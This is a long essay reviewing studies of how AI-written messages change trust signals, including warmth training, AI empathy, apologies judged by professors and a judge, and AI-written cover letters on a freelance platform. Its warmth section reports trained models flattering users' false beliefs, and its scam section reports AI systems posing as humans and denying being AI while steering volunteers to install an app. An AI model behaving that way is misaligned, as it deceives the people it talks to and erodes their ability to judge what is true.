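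A warm tone can make a company's apology more effective without making it better evidence of the company's remorse, because a company that regrets nothing can ask an AI system for that tone as easily as one that is sorry. Private apologies that people send under their own names raise further questions, because the recipient may not know that AI was involved.

### What warmth training does to accuracy

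Warmth would be evidence that an AI system serves users well if training it to be warm also made it serve them better. The most thorough experiment so far found the reverse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five AI systems on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its unmodified version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

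The unmodified versions got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.6 on the medical questions. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and nearly 12 when the user expressed sadness. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most systems identify the claim as a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

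Retraining itself doesn't seem to have caused the errors. When the researchers trained three of the systems on terse, neutral versions of the same replies, accuracy mostly stayed about the same or improved. The warm versions also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest system, so a developer who looked only at those tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing a system to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

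These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for warmth as a sign of accuracy. Suppose half the chatbots in use have had this training and the other half are wrong 20 per cent of the time. The warm ones are then wrong about 27 per cent of the time, which gives warmth a ratio of about 0.8. A user who ignores tone will think any answer has a 76 per cent chance of being right. If she treats warmth as a good sign, with a ratio of 2, she will put a warm answer at 87 per cent when the true figure is 73, so she would do better with a cue that had no information.

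In principle, a user could learn to treat warmth as a warning. But many of the people who saw reversed confidence scores in Li and Steyvers's experiment never learned the pattern, even with immediate feedback.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared different versions of AI systems rather than warmer and cooler replies from the same version. Their results are a reason to be wary of a chatbot that its developer has made friendlier, but they don't show that a kind sentence from a given chatbot makes the rest of its reply less likely to be true. The systems they tested are also old now, and commercial developers may use better training methods.

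The link between warmth and error may not be permanent either. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that AI systems may learn it from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from human raters who prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. If so, developers could train systems on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or reward warmth and accuracy together. Nobody has yet shown that either method preserves both qualities. If one did, warmth would no longer suggest that an answer is less accurate, but it would be evidence of accuracy only if less careful developers couldn't produce the same tone.

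### How people value warmth from AI systems

People often rate an AI system's warmth very highly, even when they know it comes from an AI. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) studied advice for a friend who might be about to go through a break-up. People had written 50 of the texts and GPT-4 the other 50, and the researchers chose the ones earlier readers had found most human. They then labelled the texts as human or AI, regardless of who had written them.

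In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the AI system's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality and the human advice 3.58. Readers also thought the AI system's texts showed a better grasp of the friend's feelings. The measure closest to goodwill was whether the author seemed motivated to engage with empathy. The AI system's advice scored 4.13 on this measure even when labeled as AI, while human advice labeled as human scored 3.96.

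The label made no significant difference in that experiment, but the analysis excluded nearly a third of the initial participants because they couldn't correctly recall what the researchers had told them about authorship. The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page. There, an AI label lowered quality ratings by about 0.3 points and also lowered ratings of whether the author seemed to share the friend's emotions. Readers still preferred the AI system's advice under either label.

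Rubin, Li and colleagues found a clearer penalty for the AI label in nine studies with 6,282 people, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). According to Festor and colleagues, the penalty came mainly from a perceived lack of shared emotion and concern. Participants were also willing to wait significantly longer for a human reply when an AI reply was available immediately.

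One possible reason for the difference is that Rubin's participants got replies to their own emotional experiences, whereas Festor's judged advice for an imaginary friend. Advice for a stranger can be good whoever wrote it, but when you are upset yourself, it matters whether somebody cares about you. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment. For example, a friend who listens to you tonight will probably also answer the phone next month. The paper also proposes that empathy is a weaker signal once it takes little effort or is automated. Festor and colleagues mention other possible reasons, including that they used a single question for each kind of empathy and that people may have become used to friendly AI systems.

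People's choices fit the idea that they want more than the words. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between truthfully labelled human and AI replies to distressing situations. They chose the human reply 57, 58 and 62 per cent of the time in the first three studies, but when they chose the AI reply, they rated it higher.

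Much of that advantage may come from comparison with weak human replies. In the first two studies, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and the AI system's replies scored between 0.8 and 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the third, the human replies came from people whom others had rated as highly empathetic or from trained crisis responders, and the gap shrank to about 0.2 points.

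Participants in the first two studies also thought that more effort had gone into the AI replies. This supports Maynard's argument that a careful reply looks as if it took effort even when it took almost none. It also complicates Perry's explanation for the penalty. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) argues that AI-written empathy loses credibility because empathy normally conveys effort. By effort, people may mean either the care that seems to have gone into a text or the work the sender did to write it.

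In *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Desmond Ong, who worked on the Rubin study, offers a simpler explanation for the high ratings. He says an AI system "has learned all the right things to say". Its replies resemble what counselling courses teach, so readers have good reason to find them well written. Those ratings measure how caring a text sounds, not whether the system would contradict a sad user who was wrong. The warm systems in the Oxford experiment did that less often.

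### Warmth in the hands of scammers

Scammers can be warm without any goodwill. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied romance-baiting, in which criminals spend weeks befriending someone by text before steering them into a fake investment, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (USENIX Security, 2026). For a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners, believing both were people. One was a trained university employee, and the other was an AI system with an invented life story, typing delays and deliberate typos. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, so neither partner's friendliness was evidence of goodwill.

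The volunteers trusted the AI system more, especially on measures of emotional trust. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent (about ten people) complied with the AI system's request, compared with 18 per cent (about four) for the human's. The two partners recommended different apps, however, and the human partners had only six hours of training, so real scammers might do better. But most volunteers sent the AI system far more messages than the human partner, and one described it as "a very good listener".

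Another volunteer briefly suspected that her new friend was AI because the answers were so "nice and caring". When she asked, the system replied that it was typing between work projects, and she believed it. In separate tests, the researchers gave systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same instructions to pose as a person, and none ever admitted to being AI when asked directly.

Sustained warmth requires attention, and criminal groups have supplied it by forcing thousands of trafficked workers to write messages to scam victims. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that their operations used ChatGPT every day, for example to polish messages or draft replies from a victim's chat history. None of them reported a fully automated scam. The main reason was that trafficked workers still cost less than running the AI systems.

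## How readers judge apologies and thanks that AI may have written

In the autumn of 2025, two professors at the University of Illinois accused dozens of students in an introductory data science course of cheating and faking their attendance. Students soon emailed apologies. Vigdor and Ziegler (2025) report that one of the professors, Karle Flanagan, was glad to see the first student "owning up to it". But a second and then a third email used the same phrase, "I want to sincerely apologize", and "suddenly it became a little less sincere". The professors concluded that AI had written the emails, and they read them aloud in a lecture on 17 October. The students may instead have copied from each other, but copied emails would be no better evidence of remorse.

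Flanagan believed the first email until she could compare it with the others. Most people who receive an apology get only one.

ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports that in February 2026 Tom Gilbert, a judge in Christchurch, New Zealand, asked two AI tools to draft a letter to a judge expressing remorse. He was sentencing a woman in an arson case, and the results convinced him that AI had written her letters too, "albeit with tweaks around the edges". Gilbert said he wasn't criticising her for using AI, but that a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere" in deciding whether remorse is genuine. Her lawyer had asked for a 10 per cent reduction in her sentence for remorse. Gilbert gave her 5 per cent and sentenced her to 27 months in prison.

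His reasoning amounts to giving the letters a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means they carry almost no weight as evidence for or against remorse. The tools had written a remorseful letter for a judge who had nothing to regret, so they could also write one for a defendant who felt no remorse. Gilbert apparently didn't count the letters against her, since he still gave her some credit for remorse.

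### What an AI label takes away

Ordinary readers might be less forgiving than Gilbert and see AI help as a sign of coldness. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* with both friendly and unfriendly messages. If people simply dislike senders who use AI, labeling an insult as AI-assisted should make its sender look even worse. But if the label only weakens the message as evidence about the sender, an insult should count less against them, just as a friendly message should count less in their favor.

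In the first study, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent a short message either apologising or blaming the participant. ChatGPT had written all the messages, but only half the participants saw a note saying that AI had helped with parts of theirs. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write like that, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two ratings into a score:

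score for warmth = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

This score is a likelihood ratio in another form. If a participant answers 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score is 0.8 and the ratio is 8/2, or 4. A score of 0.5 means a ratio of 1. The ratings aren't probabilities, so the ratios are only rough. The AI label made the apology weaker evidence of warmth and the blame weaker evidence of coldness.

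The second study added thanks and bragging and asked directly how warm the sender was. The label lowered the average warmth rating from 5.83 to 4.75 for apologies and from 5.59 to 4.76 for thanks. It made no significant difference for brags or blame.

Neither general dislike of AI use nor weaker evidence can easily explain that pattern alone. If the label only made a message weaker evidence about its sender, people who bragged or blamed should have seemed noticeably warmer when their messages carried it. A mild dislike of AI use may have cancelled out that benefit, or the effect may have been too small for the study to detect. The first study supports the weaker-evidence explanation more clearly, but it had only about 30 people in each group.

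People seem to dislike some things just because AI made them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when the label credited AI. Lost evidence of remorse or goodwill can't explain the lower ratings, because a painting's beauty doesn't depend on either.

The penalty is less consistent for factual text. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on AI-written apologies, cites a review of research on news. The ten studies in the review that isolated the effect of disclosing AI use didn't consistently find a loss of trust. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short nutrition text hardly changed readers' ratings. But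 only about 42 per cent of those who saw the labelled version reported that it mentioned a source, so many probably missed the label.

This difference makes sense if readers mainly want to know something about the sender. A nutrition tip is equally useful whoever typed it, but a thank-you note is meant to show that a particular person is grateful. This may also help explain why readers in the experiments by Festor and colleagues preferred the AI system's advice about an imaginary friend regardless of its label. Festor and colleagues suggest that readers judged empathy more by the wording than by their beliefs about the author.

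### How much help counts

An apology can show that the sender noticed she had done harm, decided to admit it, and knew which part had hurt. If an AI system only translates her words, the apology still shows all of this. If she gives the system one sentence about the quarrel and sends whatever it writes, the recipient learns only that she wanted to send an apology.

How much AI helped with an apology seems to affect how people judge it. As Lee recounts, Glikson and Asscher ran three experiments in 2023 about a conflict in a multilingual workplace. Participants found an apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, when the sender had used AI to write it. There was no clear penalty when the sender had used just one AI function, such as translation or grammar correction.

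In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers rated a text and its writer, then learned how much of the text AI had written. The more AI had written, the more their ratings fell on every measure, including how caring and trustworthy the writer seemed. Some readers objected to fairly small amounts. One had liked a text but felt it "lacked a soul" after learning that AI had written 20 per cent of it.

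Coman and Cardon asked professionals about managers' emails that supposedly involved low, medium or high levels of AI help, including a message of congratulations. In University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, Coman says the writing came across as professional, but managers who used medium or high levels of help risked seeming less trustworthy.

### What readers assume when nobody tells them

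Real emails rarely come with a note about AI, so Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, compared giving readers such a note with telling them nothing. They asked 647 Americans to imagine one of four situations, some personal and some professional, in which they received an email from someone else. They told one group that the sender had written the email, a second that AI had, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about AI.

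As in earlier work, participants who knew that the sender had used AI thought much less of the sender. But those who were told nothing about how the email was written formed almost exactly the same impression as those who knew that a person had written it. Even those who had just read that AI might be involved judged the sender too favourably. Yet 46 per cent of the participants had used AI to write messages themselves in the previous two weeks.

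Zhu and Molnar use a simple formula for what a reader who isn't sure should think:

impression when unsure = chance of human author × impression of a human author + chance of AI × impression of an AI user

Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers rate a sender 8 out of 10 when they know she wrote a note herself and 4 when they know AI wrote it. A reader who thinks AI writes one in four such notes should rate her 7. A reader who rates her 8 is acting as if there were no chance that AI wrote the note, which is roughly what the uninformed group did.

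Molnar's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes two experiments with more than 1,300 people aged 18 to 84. When participants knew that AI had written a message such as an emailed apology, they called the sender "lazy" and "insincere". When they didn't know, most didn't consider that AI might have written it, including people who used AI for their own writing.

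Whether this is a mistake depends on how many messages AI writes, which the 46 per cent figure doesn't measure. Someone who used AI once in two weeks may have written fifty other messages without it. If the AI users in this sample had used it for one message in twenty, AI would have written only about 2 per cent of everyone's messages, and ignoring it would hardly matter. The rate is probably higher for difficult apologies than for routine messages, because people are more likely to want help with an apology. The senders were also imagined. In real life, readers might notice when someone they know suddenly starts writing differently.

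Where AI use is common, though, this trust leads readers to rely too much on cues such as detail. In the earlier example where AI wrote half of all apologies, a reader who assumed a person had written a detailed one would put the chance of remorse at 86 per cent, when it was actually 60 per cent.

Readers tend not to suspect AI in LinkedIn posts either, as with private email. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that people trusted AI-altered and human-written posts equally, though it had predicted more trust in the AI-altered ones because they were more clearly written. Participants could barely tell which posts AI had altered, and when in doubt they assumed that a person had written them. The study also cites six experiments by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which more than 4,600 people couldn't reliably distinguish AI-written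 self-descriptions, including dating profiles, from human ones.

People are aware that others use AI to help them communicate. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research led by Zoe Purcell in which 765 Americans rated how likely they and others were to do so. They gave others 71 out of 100 and themselves 40. The data are from 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools were in wide use, so the gap may have changed. Still, people may believe that others often use AI but not consider that possibility when they read a particular message.

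### Which messages people doubt

When people do wonder about AI, they seem to be more suspicious of friendly messages than hostile ones. *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) describes University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones.

Researchers at Georgetown University showed 1,122 people pairs of social media posts about the 2024 US presidential debate and asked which one AI had probably written. According to Crónica Viva's *Usuarios apenas distinguen textos políticos hechos por IA* (2026), the posts were drawn from 696 by people and 1,690 by AI. Participants chose correctly 58.6 per cent of the time, and they were more likely to think a person had written a post if its tone was negative.

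The 58.6 per cent figure may be a little low. In SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello objects that the researchers assumed the posts they collected were human, when AI may have written some of them. Pairs containing those posts would have no right answer. If AI wrote a fifth of the supposedly human posts and people guessed at random on those pairs, they would have been right about 61 per cent of the time on the rest. Correcting for this problem would therefore probably not raise the figure much.

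Doubting friendly messages could be sensible because chatbots tend to be friendly, just as a flat tone on the appliance forum was partly a sign that AI had written the answer. But readers who rely on a weak test will wrongly suspect many people. Suppose readers can tell AI thank-you notes from human ones as well as these participants could with political posts, and that AI writes one note in ten. Suppose also that ratings of how artificial the notes seem form two bell curves of equal width, one for AI notes and one for human notes. A reader who doubts every note above the midpoint between the two averages will doubt 56 per cent of the AI notes and 44 per cent of the human ones. About seven in eight of the notes she doubts will be human, because people write far more of the notes.

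Suspicion that AI wrote a message does the most harm to sincere people who write warmly. Readers are less likely to suspect that AI wrote an angry email, so it loses less of its effect, even though the sender may have asked an AI system to make it angrier.

### Why senders keep quiet

If senders labelled the messages AI helped write, readers could discount only those, but senders have little reason to do so. In an experiment by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, which Lee also summarises, 547 people judged texts supposedly written by a person alone, by a person with AI help or entirely by AI. Participants trusted a text less and found it less authentic if they thought AI had been involved at all. They said it was important to disclose AI use, but gave lower scores to texts that disclosed it. The researchers warn that this rewards people for hiding their use of AI.

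Purcell's participants were similarly inconsistent about secrecy. When the same people judged open and secret AI use, they rated open use more acceptable (3.41 versus 2.72 on a five-point scale). When separate groups judged the two, the difference was small and not statistically significant (57 and 54 out of 100). A recipient is in the same position as the separate groups, because she sees only one email from her colleague and nothing reminds her to give him credit for admitting that AI helped.

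Hiding AI use can still backfire. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with groups including students, legal analysts and investors. Lee reports that people trusted someone less for admitting AI use, but trust fell most when a third party exposed it. Suppose a sender would lose 1 point of trust by admitting it and 2 if exposed. Hiding it then loses her less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. If hardly anyone suspects AI, that chance is usually far lower, but the Illinois students were writing to professors who could see everyone else's apologies.

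When only some senders disclose AI use, a missing label is weak evidence that a person wrote the message. If half of all apologies come from AI and one in five of those is labelled, AI still accounts for 44 per cent of the unlabelled ones. People who disclose AI use may also be more conscientious. In that case, a label would be some evidence of honesty, but readers rate the sender lower when they see one.

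### When suspicion spreads to human messages

Other experiments have found much more suspicion than Zhu and Molnar did. The earliest, *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2019), used profiles of Airbnb hosts that were all written by people. Participants trusted hosts less if they mistakenly thought AI had written their profiles, but only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. Jakesch and colleagues called this the *replicant effect*, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

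One possible reason for the difference is that if every host uses AI, a reader can't conclude from its use that a particular host is lazy or insincere. But if half of them wrote their own text, she can wonder why the others didn't.

Cao and Li extended this work in *The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity* (October 2026), which describes two experiments on a Chinese crowdsourcing platform, mostly with students aged 18 to 24. In one, 546 people played an instructor who received an apology from a student. In the other, 561 people played a teacher who received a letter of thanks. Each message came with a clear sign of AI involvement, an ambiguous one or none.

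Readers rated messages as less sincere when the signs of AI use were clearer. After setting aside variation due to the experiments' other factors, the clarity of these signs accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in sincerity ratings for apologies and 9 per cent for thanks. Those are fairly large effects for experiments of this kind.

Participants then judged a second message with no sign of AI. Some had started by watching a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation, and they were more suspicious of this second message than those who hadn't. Participants who were more suspicious found the message less sincere and, in the thank-you experiment, were also less willing to return the kindness.

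This experiment is direct evidence that thinking about AI can lead people to discount a thank-you note that gives them no particular reason for doubt. Direct evidence of this kind is missing for hedges. But the participants were young people playing a role, who weren't judging a friend or colleague. The experiment also doesn't show how long the suspicion lasts after a 90-second video.

These results seem to contradict Zhu and Molnar's, but the two pairs of researchers prompted people differently. One of Zhu and Molnar's groups read that AI might have written the email and still judged the sender generously, so the contradiction can't be explained entirely by participants not thinking of AI. A single line saying AI might have written the email may be easier to ignore than a video followed by a message with visible signs of AI.

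The two studies also measured suspicion differently. Zhu and Molnar inferred it from people's impressions of the sender, whereas Cao and Li measured it directly. A reader can become somewhat more suspicious of a message without thinking much less of the person who sent it. The setting may also matter, because teachers have had several years to get used to the possibility that students' writing comes from AI, while few people have had to consider this about thank-you notes from relatives. Nationality and age differed too, so only an experiment that varied the prompt and kept everything else the same could show which difference matters most.

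The most plausible account is that people trust a personal message by default and start to doubt it when something concrete brings AI to mind. This fits the theory of epistemic vigilance from the first section, as well as the experience of Flanagan, who was touched by one email and suspicious by the third. People who read many similar messages, such as teachers, judges or employers reviewing applications, should become suspicious sooner than people who rarely get them.

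For now, readers probably give the benefit of the doubt to someone who uses AI for a personal apology without saying so. Molnar thinks fears of widespread rejection may be overstated, though attitudes could change as people become more aware of AI (University of Michigan News, 2026). More awareness could spread the suspicion that Cao and Li found, and sincere senders might then have to show remorse in ways that are harder to delegate, such as a visit.

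Familiarity could also have the opposite effect and make readers mind AI use less. Lee points out that nobody doubts an apology because its sender used a spellchecker, and that in Schilke and Reimann's experiments people who liked technology penalised AI use less. The replicant effect suggests that if everyone uses AI for their apologies, readers may stop penalising anyone for it. But if the AI system wrote equally good apologies for everybody, readers still couldn't tell from the wording who was sorry.

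## What AI-written cover letters did to hiring on one platform

Freelancer.com, a website where people hire remote workers for small digital jobs, logged which cover letters its own AI tool had written, who got each job and how the job turned out. A private apology, by comparison, usually leaves no record of whether AI wrote it or whether the sender meant it. Two teams of economists have used the site's logs to study what happened to one trust cue, a letter tailored to the job.

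An employer on the site posts a short description of a task, such as adding a scrolling section to a web page. Workers reply with a price, called a bid, and a short letter. The site ranks the applications by a reputation score based mostly on past reviews. The employer can message some applicants before hiring one or none. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin says that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes. A letter that discusses the details of the task suggests that the worker has read the description and might do the job properly.

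On 19 April 2023, the site launched the AI Bid Writer without announcing it beforehand. With one click, workers could generate a letter based on the job description and their profile, then edit it or send it unchanged. Only workers on the $8.95-a-month plan or a more expensive one could use the tool. Employers couldn't see which plan a worker had or whether the tool had written a letter, so they had only the text to judge by.

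### How much less weight employers gave to tailoring

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) analysed about 5.8 million bids on web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. It measured tailoring by how closely the words in a letter matched the job description, giving rarer words more weight. The score therefore measures attention to the job rather than good writing. For the scrolling job, one letter by the AI Bid Writer scored 0.54 out of 1. A worker's letter written without the tool, ending "Plz chat now bro!", scored 0.34, and a polished stock letter scored 0.001.

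The researchers compared the letters of 3,853 workers who had access to the tool with those of 14,395 who didn't, before and after the launch. Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously sent generic letters gained the most from access, so the gap between careful and careless applicants narrowed. Access may also have increased callbacks, meaning messages from an employer, by about 5 per cent, but that result didn't hold when the researchers relaxed their assumptions.

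After the launch, the tool wrote 16.8 per cent of all letters. Workers sent over three quarters of these within a minute of clicking the button.

Employers soon gave tailoring less weight. Before the launch, when the average chance of a callback was about 6 per cent, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another by the same worker had about a 0.5 percentage point better chance. Afterwards, that advantage fell by 52 per cent, to about 0.24 points, and the advantage for job offers disappeared.

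The reward for tailoring fell at every level, from slightly tailored letters to the most tailored ones. This suggests that employers were giving tailoring less weight, and not just that AI had made most letters so tailored that a little more made no difference.

The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. The larger fall suggests that employers recognised some of the AI letters, or that they learned less from matching words when the rest of the letter was bland. The 36 per cent fall matters more for dilution, because workers who hadn't used the tool also got less credit for tailoring. Some of them may have used ChatGPT, though, so the loss may not have fallen only on people who wrote their own letters.

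The link weakened by 51 per cent among employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch, and by 28.5 per cent among the rest. Before the launch, the experienced employers gave tailoring nearly 40 per cent more weight than the others did. Afterwards, the two groups gave it almost the same weight. Experience therefore seems to have made employers quicker to drop their extra trust in tailoring, but not more suspicious of it than the others.

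They probably didn't learn this from bad hires, because few employers hire repeatedly on the site and the fall came within the first month. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may have noticed an unusual number of polished letters or heard about AI in the news. Flanagan, the Illinois professor, also became suspicious by comparing her students' apologies.

The 52 per cent figure is an imperfect measure of the tool's effect. All employers on the site faced the new mixture of letters, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. GPT-4, a more capable AI system than the one behind the original ChatGPT, also came out five weeks before the tool. The researchers allowed for its release in a month-by-month analysis and still found a drop after the tool's launch. Their data also begin after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they don't capture any trust that employers had already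 lost by January.

### Whether tailored letters still predicted good work

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs, from January 2021 to July 2024, to measure both how much employers relied on tailoring in cover letters (cue use) and how well tailoring predicted a worker's quality (cue validity). Callbacks and offers measure only cue use, so they can't show whether employers were right to give tailoring less weight.

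They had an AI system score letters from 0 to 18 on questions such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood its goal. Tailoring counted for more than general quality, and a letter copied almost word for word from the worker's earlier application got no points for tailoring. They mainly compared letters from before ChatGPT's release with letters from late March 2024 onwards.

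Before ChatGPT, a cover letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less, when bids averaged about $149. In 2024, the same difference in score helped only as much as bidding $15 less. These estimates include only applications that the employer had probably looked at, which matters because the average number of applications per job had more than doubled.

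The researchers then looked at whether the hired worker completed the job and got a five-star rating. Before ChatGPT, each extra point in the letter's score went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of this, or about 5 percentage points for one standard deviation. In 2024, the relationship was almost exactly zero. That estimate comes from only 1,659 hires, but it is precise enough that a relationship even a third as strong as the old one is unlikely. After adjusting for price, reputation and other visible differences, the researchers could rule out only relationships at least about half as strong as the old one.

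The time workers spent on applications explains much of the change. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and were more likely to do the job well. In 2024, time spent still predicted a good result, but employers can't see how long a worker spent. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer were less tailored, perhaps because workers edited out some of the details the tool had repeated from the job description.

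Effort may still show in other ways. Cui and colleagues found that when a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on an AI-written letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher. The average chance was 0.44 per cent. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so this doesn't show that editing improves their chances.

Galdin and Silbert found that scores varied more in 2024 than before, so the cue did not fail because AI made all letters look alike. Employers could still see which letters were more tailored, but they could no longer tell from this who would do good work.

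Employers apparently still put too much weight on tailoring. It had almost no measured relationship with workers' ratings any more, but employers still gave it 58 per cent of its old dollar value. This comparison calls for some caution because only hired workers get ratings. A worker hired despite a generic letter probably had some other strength, which makes letters look less informative than they are. But that problem affected both periods, so it can't easily explain why the relationship disappeared.

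### Whether a sixth of the letters could do this much damage

Under the dilution formula, even a share as small as 16.8 per cent can halve the value of a cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the applicants are good workers. Without AI, good workers send a highly tailored letter 15 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. A highly tailored letter then has a 75 per cent chance of coming from a good worker, 25 percentage points higher than the chance for a random letter.

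If the tool writes 16.8 per cent of the letters, and 70 per cent of those are highly tailored regardless of the applicant, the pooled ratio falls to about 1.5 and the chance to 60 per cent, so the advantage shrinks from 25 points to 10. The tool then accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the highly tailored letters, though it writes only a sixth of all letters.

AI's true share was probably higher, because neither team could see who used GPT-4 or other outside AI systems. In Galdin and Silbert's data, letters that took a minute scored about 5.5 before ChatGPT. In 2024, letters that took a minute without the site's tool scored about 7.7. Many of these workers had probably pasted in a letter from ChatGPT, though they may instead have become faster writers. If outside systems wrote another 16.8 per cent of the letters in the example, the advantage of a highly tailored letter would shrink to less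 than 6 points.

The example shows only that the measured share is large enough to cause serious dilution. It can't confirm the 52 per cent figure, because the formula describes validity, while callbacks reflect what employers believed.

### What happened to newcomers and skilled workers

As employers gave letters less weight, they relied more on reputation. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation scores and callbacks grew 22 per cent stronger, although the link with job offers hardly changed. Wages and the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project also stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that work histories partly replaced the information that letters had lost.

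A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. A careful application now does less to make up for that, so the change may favour established workers. The measured shift is modest, though. A reputation score 0.2 higher (roughly the gap between workers with and without access to the tool) was associated with a callback rate 1.2 percentage points higher before the launch and 1.4 points higher after it. The study didn't measure whether newcomers lost jobs.

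Who gets hired can also change while the total number of hires stays stable. Galdin and Silbert simulated this using data from before ChatGPT. In the simulation, workers choose a price and how much effort to put into a letter. More able workers find that effort easier, as they do studying in Spence's education example, so they send better letters. The researchers then made writing effortless for everyone, so employers could judge workers only by price and visible facts such as reputation and country.

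Without informative letters, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Yet the total number of hires fell by only about 1.5 per cent. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired less able workers but paid them less. Skilled workers could therefore have lost substantially even though Cui and colleagues observed steady hiring.

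Skilled workers lost out in the simulation partly because they tended to need higher pay, which a good letter had helped them justify. Reputation and the other facts employers could see explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. If that estimate is right, employers who relied more on reputation recovered little of the information they had got from letters. Hiring also shifted much less between workers with different reputations or from different countries than between more and less able workers, so able workers with established reputations lost out too.

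The simulation depends on strong assumptions. One is that employers learn nothing from letters, although real employers in 2024 still preferred tailored ones. Others are that AI doesn't change how well people work or which jobs employers post, that employers don't respond by trying workers out first, and that they don't treat a low price as a sign of poor quality.

The most important assumption is that workers' ability can be inferred from the effort they put into applications and the prices they asked for. A skilled programmer who hated writing letters would count as less able. The 19 and 14 per cent figures are therefore estimates of what could happen in a simplified market, and nobody has observed them in actual hiring.

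### What other hiring experiments found

A controlled experiment can measure ability separately from the application. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) recruited 343 people with experience in fields such as data science or retail start-ups. Each wrote job applications or business pitches in a field they knew and one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. They knew which texts had been written with ChatGPT.

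ChatGPT made the texts look better but more alike, and it increased evaluators' errors by between 4 and 9 per cent, depending on the measure. Evaluators found it harder to tell which writers were the experts, although their average estimate of the chance that a writer was an expert stayed at 45 per cent. They were willing to pay about $39 for further checks, compared with $37 when the writer hadn't used ChatGPT.

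The damage was small partly because the evaluators weren't very accurate to begin with. On the simplest measure, the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth, their error was 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Half the texts came from experts, and someone who answered "50 per cent" every time would have had a lower error, 0.25. Evaluators rated experts as somewhat more likely to be experts than non-experts, but they were too sure of their guesses.

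AI also made some applications more informative. Among writers from countries where English isn't a main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, so evaluators judged these writers more accurately. Experts may get better text out of ChatGPT because they know more technical English than beginners do. As with the apologies discussed earlier, the effect depends on whether AI gives more help to people who have the quality being judged.

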